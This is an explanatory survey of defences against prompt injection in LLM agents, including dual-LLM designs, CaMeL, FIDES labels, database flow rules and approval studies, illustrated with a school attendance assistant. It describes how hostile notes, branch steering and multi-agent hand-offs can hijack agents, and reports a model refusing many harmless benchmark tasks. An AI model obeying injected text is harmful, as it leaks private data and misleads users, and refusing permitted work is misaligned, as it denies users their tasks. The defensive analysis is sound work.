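Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into two large language models (LLMs). The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them, runs the tools, and stores text in named variables.

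If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works like this:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1, without showing it to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

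The privileged model receives only the variable names, so instructions in the email can't reach it. The quarantined model may follow those instructions, but the only result would be a bad summary.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list, such as "illness" or "appointment", the controller can check that its answer is on the list and then pass the answer to the privileged model. Any other text the quarantined model writes must stay in a variable, because an injected instruction could make it write a new injection.

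Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model would undo the protection. The user can also still be deceived, because the controller displays whatever the quarantined model has written. The fraudulent message in bunq's app, for example, could still have appeared. But Willison had even less faith in asking users to approve every action, since he expected them to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

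### Six designs and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build a safer assistant, including Willison's. The researchers, from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and several other organisations, doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models. They recommend narrower assistants in which untrusted text, once a model has read it, cannot trigger any action that could do harm.

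| Design | How it works | What the assistant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developer did not foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | The ability to add a step after seeing a result |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and the software combines the answers | Details that do not fit the format, and tasks that need several documents at once |
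| Dual LLM | Willison's two models and controller | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and quarantined models | The same, though a program can allow for more possibilities |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Replies that respond to the user's exact words |

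Context minimisation protects against malicious text in the user's own request, so it would do little to stop attacks in absence notes. The other designs deal with text from outsiders, but some give only partial protection. For example, if a user asks a plan-then-execute assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry could not add another recipient, but it could change what the email says.

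### A database assistant that never reads its results

One of the paper's ten case studies is a database assistant much like PowerSchool's PowerBuddy. A user might ask it to show the distribution of salaries in a department. The model writes an SQL query, then writes Python code to analyse the results or draw a chart. It examines the output and revises its work until it rates the answer as good enough. This lets people who don't know SQL get useful answers, but text in the database can redirect the model when it examines the results.

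In the safer version, the model writes the query and the analysis code from the user's question alone. Ordinary software runs both and shows them the result, and no model receives anything from the database. This would have stopped the attacks in the 2023 job-advert experiment.

The safer assistant can't correct a bad query, because its model doesn't see the results. Suppose a registrar asks for unexplained absences, and the model writes a query for the code "U" when the school uses "N". An ordinary assistant would probably detect the empty result and try another query. The safer one would show an empty table, and the registrar might conclude that every absence had an explanation. If the developer lets the model check the results to prevent such mistakes, the risk of injection returns.

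A school would also lose summaries of what families have written. The assistant could count absences by year group, or list them with the parents' notes in a column, but the registrar would have to read the notes. That is a small loss for an assistant that mostly answers questions about numbers, and many of the questions school leaders ask about attendance are numerical.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend running the Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. The sandbox doesn't make the assistant less useful, but an analysis or chart can still reveal confidential data. They consider it impractical to have the user approve every step, because a single question can lead to many queries.

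A design for screening résumés could be adapted as a compromise for absence notes. The privileged model writes a template for the answer, with blanks for facts such as years of experience. A separate quarantined model reads each résumé and supplies the facts, and ordinary code fills in the blanks. A candidate can still get a false number into the template, but can't affect what the assistant reports about anyone else.

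For absence notes, the template might be "__ families reported illness and __ asked for work to be sent home". The registrar would learn that somebody had asked for work, but not that the request was for Maya's maths sheet. A more serious problem is a note that fits no category, such as one from a parent whose child is afraid to come to school. The software would have to show such notes to the registrar in full.

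### The flaw that CaMeL fixes

Using two models is not enough to prevent injection if the quarantined one supplies a detail that a tool then uses. Willison (2025) illustrates this in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with an example from Google DeepMind's paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address is in the notes of their last meeting. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to read the notes, and a hostile instruction there can make it return the attacker's address instead.

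*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a system designed to close this gap. The privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program line by line. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model to get it and stores the answer in a variable.

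The interpreter also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value calculated from other values inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the call and the tags, then allows or refuses the call. One policy might always let the assistant read email but let it send email only to a trusted address. Since Bob's address came from the meeting notes, the interpreter would not trust it automatically, and could ask the user to approve it.

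*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows the difference with computer-checked proofs. In its example, an assistant with access to private notes answers an email. Without tags, an injected instruction can make the quarantined model quote the notes in its reply, which the assistant then sends. With tags, no message from the assistant reaches the attacker, whatever the quarantined model writes. This guarantee is much stronger than a low attack success rate because it does not depend on which attacks the researchers tried. However, an attacker who can see refused tool calls, including their text, may still learn something about the notes, so a supplier should keep that text out of any error message that outsiders can see.

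These proofs assume a correct interpreter, and the real one has gaps, though programmers can fix them permanently. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a mathematical model of CaMeL's design, but also reports that the actual interpreter can miss some ways untrusted text affects a value. For example, a plan might set "urgent" to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a note mentions a hospital. If the note doesn't, "urgent" stays "no" and may keep its trusted tag, even though the note determined the outcome.

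### The absence summary in CaMeL

If the registrar asked for the week's unexplained absences and a summary of what families had written, the privileged model might write a plan like this simplified one:

```
absences = get_absences(week="this week", code="no reason")
for absence in absences:
    summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this note", absence.note)
    show_row(absence.pupil, absence.date, summary)
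```

The privileged model writes the whole plan before anything fetches Maya's note. A hostile instruction in the note could not add a step that sends an email or changes an absence code, because the interpreter runs only the steps in the plan. It also could not make the first line fetch counsellors' notes or another week's absences. It could not remove a pupil from the list, because ordinary code goes through the rows and shows each one.

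An injection in the note could still change the note's summary. It might make the quarantined model write that the head teacher had already approved the absence, but a parent could also just write that in the note. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly point out that an injection in a well-isolated product review achieves little more than a dishonest review would. The injection is slightly worse in the school, because the registrar may mistake the claim for the assistant's own finding. Showing the original note beside the summary would help.

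The plan protects the other pupils only because the quarantined model reads each note separately. The privileged model could instead have joined the notes and asked for one summary, which would be a natural choice because a registrar who asks for a summary probably wants a paragraph rather than forty sentences. But then one hostile note could make the quarantined model leave out another pupil or misreport what that pupil's family wrote. Both plans satisfy CaMeL's guarantee, which covers which tools run and with what data. A supplier that wanted to prevent such false answers would have to require separate reading as well.

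Suppose the registrar next says, "Email the teachers about any work that families have asked for." The quarantined model would find the teacher's name and the request in each note. The plan would then look up the teacher's address in the staff directory and send a message. A policy could block emails to any address that isn't in the directory, so a hostile note could not cause pupils' details to be sent to a stranger. The note could still cause the email to go to the wrong teacher or contain a misleading message, and the teacher would receive it from the school office.

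CaMeL may also improve privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model receives the registrar's request but not the families' notes. Reading a note is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be smaller, and a school or its supplier might be able to run it on its own computers.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti also helped to create. It simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service, and an office with email, a calendar and files. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, such as sending somebody a malicious link. The agent works on an ordinary task with simulated tools, which return text containing an injection. The benchmark records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

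Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models on an adapted version of AgentDojo. They split the tools in each setting among several agents, added another agent to coordinate them, and gave every agent its own copy of CaMeL. Pairing each task with each attack goal in the same setting produced 949 tests per model. The table compares these teams with undefended ones. The figures for completed tasks come from runs without an attack.

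| Model | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack on the two most vulnerable models, but those models then completed only about half as many tasks. The strongest models' completion rates fell much less. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test. On the 45 tasks it did not refuse, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

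The researchers set no policies, so the results show what CaMeL achieves just by fixing the plan in advance. Policies would add protection against attacks like the one on Bob's address, but would probably block some legitimate actions. Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both this paper and the original one, so the test is not fully independent. Ma and colleagues, some of whom had developed competing defences, had less reason to favour CaMeL but still found it the most effective.

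The case for CaMeL is weakest with GPT-5.5, which resisted all 949 attacks without any defence and completed about 13 fewer of the 97 tasks when CaMeL was added. But AgentDojo's attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker might succeed. In coding tests of Fable 5.1, a trained attacker succeeded in more than half of its attempts, which suggests that they are right. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

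Whether CaMeL's protection is worth the lost tasks depends on what the assistant can do. If it can email outsiders or change records, a guarantee about its actions is valuable even when the model seems to resist every known attack. If it only answers the registrar's questions, the main danger is a false answer, and CaMeL offers much less protection against that.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

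Most of the failed tasks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* failed because the privileged model had to write the plan before it saw any data, and sometimes the need for another step became clear only afterwards. In a separate test on industrial equipment records, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested period sometimes returned data for a different one, and the rest of the plan still ran as written. A registrar could get last week's absences under this week's heading in the same way.

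Some requests let the untrusted text determine the whole plan. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The registrar might similarly ask the assistant to "Deal with whatever parents have asked for this week". CaMeL handles these requests badly, but they are also the most dangerous for an ordinary assistant. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on such tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the two kinds of more specific task. Refusing such a request may therefore be better than carrying it out. The registrar could instead name the kinds of request the assistant should handle, which would let the privileged model make a plan.

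A plan can also include branches for different possibilities. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen, as an assistant might have to with an old record system that offers no tools. Their agent could not see the screen while planning, so it had to prepare for whatever might appear there. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. It kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, which is impressive for an agent that plans without seeing the screen but too low for most office work.

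Branches in a plan allow a new kind of attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can trick the quarantined model into choosing the wrong branch. In one of their attacks, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click through to a malicious site, because the plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices. In a school, a plan might send notes about illness to the nurse and notes about holidays to the head teacher. A parent who wanted to avoid the head teacher's attention could lie that the child was ill, or could word a note about a holiday so that the quarantined model classed it as an illness.

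### Writing the policies and waiting for the answer

Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL's main limitations include the need for someone to write and update its policies and the risk that users will tire of approving actions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about anything that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

This objection is stronger for a general-purpose assistant than for a school's assistant. A supplier like Arbor already provides a small set of tools and knows what each one does, so it could write the policies once for all its schools. Each school would then decide only a few things, such as whether the assistant may email parents. A mistake in these policies would affect all of those schools, but a supplier is more likely than a school office to employ someone who can find it.

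Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT makes some policies easier to enforce by checking the whole plan before any of it runs. CaMeL examines one tool call at a time, so it cannot easily express a rule about the order of steps, such as "never change an absence code before a member of staff has approved it". CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of every path it could take, then uses a program called a model checker to look for a path that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can repair the plan. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops, and rules that depend on the actual data still can't be checked until the plan runs.

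CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured delays one to two orders of magnitude longer than with an undefended agent, so an answer that normally takes four seconds could take anything from 40 seconds to almost seven minutes. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than filters and protective instructions. Both papers promote competing defences, but their agreement and the extra work CaMeL does make the result plausible. *ToolFence* used the same model in both roles, so a smaller quarantined model might reduce the delay. A registrar could also have a weekly summary prepared overnight, though few people would wait several minutes for the answer to a quick question.

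Two newer defences reduce an agent's usefulness less. Progent restricts the agent to the tool calls that the user's request seems to need. ROPE allows a sensitive detail, such as a recipient's address, only if it can trace the detail back to the user. Ma and colleagues, some of whom created ROPE, found that each defence reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points. However, 7.7% of their adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini still got past Progent.

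### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but products such as ServiceNow's Now Assist pass work between several agents. In an experiment with a database of job applicants, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how this can defeat CaMeL. One agent could query the database, another could send emails and Slack messages, and a third coordinated them. All three used CaMeL and ran on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack.

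An instruction hidden in the database did not affect the first agent or the coordinator, because neither agent's privileged model saw it. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, and that agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction, added a step to its plan, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address as well as sending them to Julie.

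Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the 949 tests worked this way. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, makes each agent send its instructions separately from any text that came from a tool. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instructions and the names of the variables that hold the text, but not the text itself. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models.

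Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional drop in task completion modest, which is fair for the strongest models but not for the others. GPT-5.5 completed 66.0% of tasks with multi-CaMeL, compared with 73.2% when each agent had ordinary CaMeL. GPT-4.1 fell from 38.1% to 24.7%, less than a third of its rate with no defense. A supplier that wanted this protection would need to pay for a leading model, at least for planning.

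### Products that use part of the idea

Google has adopted part of this approach in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a "User Alignment Critic", partly inspired by Willison's design and CaMeL. The critic checks whether each action proposed by Chrome's agent serves the user's goal, and can block actions that don't. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't directly redirect it.

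This is weaker than CaMeL because the model that plans the actions still reads the page. Parker acknowledges that this model is "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. The critic should stop an action unrelated to the user's request, but it may have trouble catching one that looks right except for a wrong detail. Unlike CaMeL, this design lets the agent change its plan as it goes. Google Cloud promotes the same critic to businesses that use Chrome's automatic browsing, and more confidently says that it vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly".

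Full versions have been slower to reach customers. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, which cites research from April 2026, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, writes that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the two-model design. Most of the products he names, such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, are general tools for programmers. A fixed plan would restrict these products most, because programmers constantly give them open-ended tasks.

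A product with one narrow job can separate reading from acting with a simpler design than CaMeL. In Arbor's Auto Absence, for example, the model can only propose an absence record for a member of staff to approve. Ask Arbor does a broader job and separates the two less. According to Arbor, the model that requests tool calls also receives the data they return, so if those data include a parent's note, the same model reads the note and can request the next tool call.

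## Limiting what data the assistant can reach and where it can send it

Even if the same model reads the notes and requests the tool calls, other controls can limit what an attacker can achieve with a malicious note. Microsoft (2025) calls a defence deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, however the model behaves, and probabilistic if it only makes the attack less likely to succeed. Ordinary code can provide deterministic defences by controlling which records reach the model, which tool calls run and where data can go.

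### Labels for trust and readers

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that labels every piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Code outside the model updates these labels as the assistant works.

When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. In symbols, t is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), R is the set of permitted readers, and ⊔ means "combined with":

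```
(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t₁ ⊔ t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)
```

The combination t₁ ⊔ t₂ is T only if both t₁ and t₂ are T. The set R₁ ∩ R₂ contains only the people who may read both pieces. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything in the prompt.

Before the assistant sends an email, the software checks two conditions:

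```
t(call) ⊔ t(recipient) ⊔ t(message) = T
recipients ⊆ R(message)
```

The top line requires that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send the email, the choice of recipient or the message. The bottom line requires every recipient to be allowed to read everything that went into the message. If either condition fails, the email is not sent. The bottom condition alone would limit the harm from an injection without stopping it, because a malicious note could then trigger emails only to people already entitled to the contents.

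### An email after a parent's note

Suppose the registrar asks the assistant to email Mr Ellis about what Maya's family wants. The registrar's request is trusted. The note is untrusted, and its permitted readers are Maya's parents, the registrar and Mr Ellis. If the model reads the note, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, so the software blocks the email. This happens even though the note is honest, because the check doesn't depend on the note's content.

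FIDES avoids this by hiding the note from the model. When a tool returns data that would make the labels stricter, the software hides the data in a variable, as in Willison's two-model design. The model can then request an email to Mr Ellis with the variable as the message. Costa and colleagues also describe a slightly looser policy that allows untrusted text in the message as long as the call and the recipient are trusted. Under that policy the email is sent, and the note can't change who receives it because the model chose the recipient without reading the note.

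Suppose the registrar also wants to include a remark from a counsellor's note that only the registrar and the counsellor may read. The permitted readers of the combined message are {parents, registrar, Mr Ellis} ∩ {registrar, counsellor}, which leaves only the registrar. The software blocks the email to Mr Ellis, even though there has been no attack.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES does not need the whole plan in advance, since the model chooses each step after the previous one. If a step depends on what a note says, a policy may let the main model see a yes-or-no answer from a separate model, much like the fixed-list answers Willison allows. Costa and colleagues ran their tests without the code that enforces such short answers, so their results don't measure how well this works.

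### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

In tests on AgentDojo using GPT-4o, an ordinary assistant carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks turned off, about as many as the best probabilistic defence in the comparison, and none with the checks turned on. Adding the checks to the ordinary assistant also stopped every attack, so hiding text in variables is mainly useful for letting the assistant finish more of its work under the checks.

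AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded 20 successful attacks on the ordinary assistant with checks and three on FIDES. The researchers reported zero for both because they inspected these attacks and decided that none was a real success. In some cases the software had blocked the tool call, and in others the policy permitted the action. But some injections had changed the wording of a text without changing what the assistant did, and a registrar who read a summary altered this way could get a false answer.

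The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary assistant, no checks | Ordinary assistant, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks cut the ordinary assistant's average completion rate across the four settings from 84% to 42%, while FIDES averaged 50%. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES's lead over the ordinary assistant with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

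Costa and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest, which is hard to accept for GPT-4o. The smallest loss they report, 6.3%, is for o1 with the policy checks off. Some of the lost tasks were ones a bank should refuse, such as reading a file and doing whatever it says. Others failed because GPT-4o mixed up variable names, which newer models would probably do less often.

The labels also don't stop the assistant from making poor decisions. One task was to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The model could see the amounts and dates but not the untrusted descriptions, so it judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The policy correctly allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced it.

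### Where the labels come from and how they spread

Someone has to assign the labels, which is easier in a record system than in an inbox. A school can treat an absence code picked from a list as trusted and the text in the reason box as untrusted, and its existing permissions show who may read each field. For emails, the researchers had to infer the permitted readers from the sender and recipients.

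As an assistant combines more data, the labels on the result can only get stricter. If it summarises notes from forty families, only the few staff who may read all forty families' notes may read the summary. That restriction is right for the summary but excessive for a message that says only "forty families wrote this week". Labels become useless once everything carries all of them, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls "label explosion".

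*Sightline* (2026) tries to remove unnecessary labels by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call and dropping the labels of the rest. Its method removed significantly more of them than six of the seven other methods compared, and no attack got past a rule about trust. But the estimate can be wrong, so a system that relies on it loses some of the certainty that made labels attractive.

FIDES tracks data that the assistant copies, but not what an observer could infer from its actions. For example, if an assistant emails the nurse only when a note mentions illness, anyone who sees that the email went out learns that the note mentions illness. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because preventing such leaks would mean blocking almost every outgoing action after the assistant had read anything confidential. In July 2025 Microsoft listed FIDES among its research projects, separately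 from the protections it was already using.

### When the user is an administrator

A simpler limit is to give the assistant the same database access as the person using it. If an assistant can read only the records for a teacher's own classes, a malicious note can't make it reveal records from other teachers' classes. The Supabase assistant lacked this limit because its account was exempt from the database's row-level access rules.

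Limiting the assistant to its user's permissions helps much less when the user is the registrar, because the registrar is allowed to read the whole school's records and the database correctly allows each query. Microsoft writes that these attacks depend on the assistant having its user's permissions, and in AppOmni's test of ServiceNow, an administrator's permissions were enough for the attack to work.

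The assistant needs less access than its user. A registrar may be entitled to read counselling notes, but an assistant summarising attendance does not need them. Microsoft advises developers to give an agent the fewest privileges its task requires, only when it needs them, and to remove them after each use. A supplier could create a separate database account for each kind of question, such as one that can read only this term's absences. The registrar, or ordinary code, would have to choose the account, because if the model could choose, someone could write a note instructing it to pick a broader one.

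Some office products already offer some of these limits. An organisation that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, so a school could exclude its counselling files even when the person asking has permission to open them.

The assistant can also answer most questions about attendance without permission to change anything. A read-only account protects the register however a note is worded, but it does not prevent false answers. Supabase's read-only mode has the same limitation.

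### Keeping free text out of bulk queries

The database can also hide certain columns from the assistant. For questions about the whole school, it could provide a view, a saved query that shows only selected columns, such as pupil number, date and absence code. The assistant could then count or list absences without any text written by parents entering the prompt.

When the registrar needs to know what a family has written, the assistant could fetch the pupil's notes through a second account that can read only that pupil's records. If a parent wrote a malicious note, the model reading it could then access only records about that parent's own child, many of which the parent could already see. This would remove most of what a parent could gain by stealing data.

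The assistant could no longer produce the school-wide summary of notes, which would need something like the separate readers in CaMeL. The supplier would also have to check every column it left in the view, because people can type a sentence into a box meant for a preferred name.

### Rules about combining data

Access permissions determine who may read a row, but not what other data they may combine it with. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose data flow control, in which the database enforces rules on how data may be combined. The database can trace which stored rows contributed to each row of a query's result, so it can check them against the rules before returning the result.

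Their rule against prompt injection adds a column called "sanitized" to every table. The column is false for anything that a user or an AI agent wrote, and becomes true only after some check. The rule itself is short:

```
POLICY OVER T
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

When a query uses table T, the database returns a result row only if every row that contributed to it has passed the check. Distrusting what agents write is sensible because an assistant may have copied the text from a stranger, as in the Word document attack on Copilot.

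If a school applied the rule to its absence table as it stands and nobody had checked Maya's note, her whole absence would disappear from the registrar's list, including the date and the code. A count of absences by year group would omit every year group with an unchecked note. The school could avoid this by keeping notes in a separate table, so that the rule affected only queries that used them.

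What the check should be is also unclear. Summers and colleagues suggest validation by a person or a search for suspicious patterns. A pattern search would miss text that looks ordinary, and the database would then reliably enforce the mistaken judgement that the text is safe.

Other rules in the paper are more promising for administrators. One blocks any statistic that mixes students of different ethnic groups, by counting the groups that contributed to it. A school could use a similar count to require that everything the assistant fetches for a letter home come from one pupil's records. Access permissions could not enforce this, because the registrar is allowed to read every pupil's records. Another rule controls how a record can change, and a school could adapt it so that an absence code changes only if the database holds a staff member's approval.

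The prototype added almost no time to most test queries. In *Data Flow Control*, a further paper with Wu, Summers (2026) found the same on five database systems. These tests measured speed, not resistance to attacks. The rules also apply to only one query at a time, so an assistant could still fetch two pupils' records separately and combine them afterwards.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to everything an agent does. The software records the agent's tool calls and results as database tables, then checks each new call against the data that led to it. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again, and while doing so the agent reads an email that contains an instruction to buy diet pills too. The software blocks the pills because the product came from the email rather than the user's order history. It then reports which rule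 the call broke and where the agent may get the data, so the agent can try again.

This reduced attack success rates on four benchmarks from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. The share of tasks completed rose by up to 12.7%, probably because the explanations helped agents recover. However, the researchers had a model draft rules for each task and checked the rules by hand. A school office could not do this for every question, though a supplier might do it for the most common ones.

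### Links and messages

Redirects can get around lists of approved websites, like Salesforce's Trusted URLs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a link to an approved site can redirect the browser to one that is not on the list. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

OpenAI instead checks the exact address. ChatGPT loads a page or image automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that address on the public web. An address built to include a pupil's name would almost certainly not be in the crawler's index. When an address is not in the index, ChatGPT tries another page or warns the user, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may show the user the information the request would send. The check covers only data sent in the address, so a page that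 loads may still contain misleading text or instructions.

Email is harder to control in a school, because the attacker may be a legitimate recipient. A supplier could let the assistant send email only to addresses in the staff directory and to guardians on file. This would keep data from strangers, but not from a malicious parent whose address is on file. The software would also have to check whether the recipient is allowed to see the data in the message, as FIDES does, and refuse to send a parent anything drawn from another family's records.

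### Whether people check what they approve

Many products rely on a person to approve risky actions. Microsoft considers this potentially very effective and gives the example of Copilot in Outlook, which drafts an email that the user must approve and send. However, the evidence suggests that people often do not check carefully.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an AI assistant that asked permission to run commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

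Anthropic published this study to support its own automated alternative, and the testers may have been careless because they had no real projects to protect. But they were professionals who knew somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic's data on real use support the same conclusion, since users approve 97% of such requests, although most of those requests were presumably harmless.

People did better in a study closer to office work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

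There were only 18 requests, all in plain language, which probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's result. Some approvals may also have been deliberate, since 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. More worryingly, 12 of them let it read private messages. Nobody attacked the assistant, so the study does not show how well people would recognise an action that came from an injection.

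Yan also tested whether people could avoid repeated decisions by setting rules in advance. Each participant in another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, a smaller share than the people who had set no rules.

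Even a careful person may lack the information to decide whether to approve an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information "may not be located in the action". If the assistant asks the registrar to approve changing Tuesday's code for pupil 3141 to "illness", the request looks routine. The registrar would need to know whether the suggestion came from the school's own rules or from a sentence a parent typed.

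Labels like those in FIDES could supply this information. The request could include the sentence "This change is based on text from a parent." The software could also ask the registrar only when the labels would otherwise block an action. The registrar would then see fewer requests and have more reason to read them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites recent work that reduced the number of requests this way while keeping the agent useful.

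It may also help to ask users to approve larger decisions rather than individual actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently read the plans.

In auto mode, Anthropic's alternative, a model checks each action instead of a person. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. In a separate test of 720 injection attempts, none succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without it was only 0.09%, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. The check is still probabilistic, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would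 become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans, so some office workers will no longer see an approval request before each action.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns several of these limits into a simple test for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

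- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state (such as editing a record) or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, which usually means a person approves its actions. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but C also includes changing records, so the rule covers an assistant that could alter the register but cannot send data out.

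A registrar's assistant that reads notes, sees pupils' records and sends emails combines untrusted text, private data and the ability to act. If it needed approval to send or change anything, it could still summarise notes. If it could use only codes and text from trusted staff, it could update records and send letters on its own. Removing its access to private data is hardly possible, because the notes themselves are private.

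An agent may change its combination of properties during a session if the change doesn't complete a route for an attack. Meta gives the example of an agent that browses the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Similarly, a school's assistant could lose its email function before reading notes at the end of a session.

The blogger mbgsec (2025) welcomed the rule as a hard boundary and was pleased that Meta had called prompt injection an unsolved weakness. The security vendor Evoke Security (2025) considers the rule a good starting point but not enough. It objects that an agent with A and B may depend on human approval, and that this shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Anthropic's study, published nine months later, supports this objection when approval requests are frequent and technical.

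The diagram that accompanied the rule is also misleading. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), it labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". In Blue41's demonstration, bunq's assistant had only properties A and B, yet it still showed its user a fraudulent message. Meta's text is more careful, noting that the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response and that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

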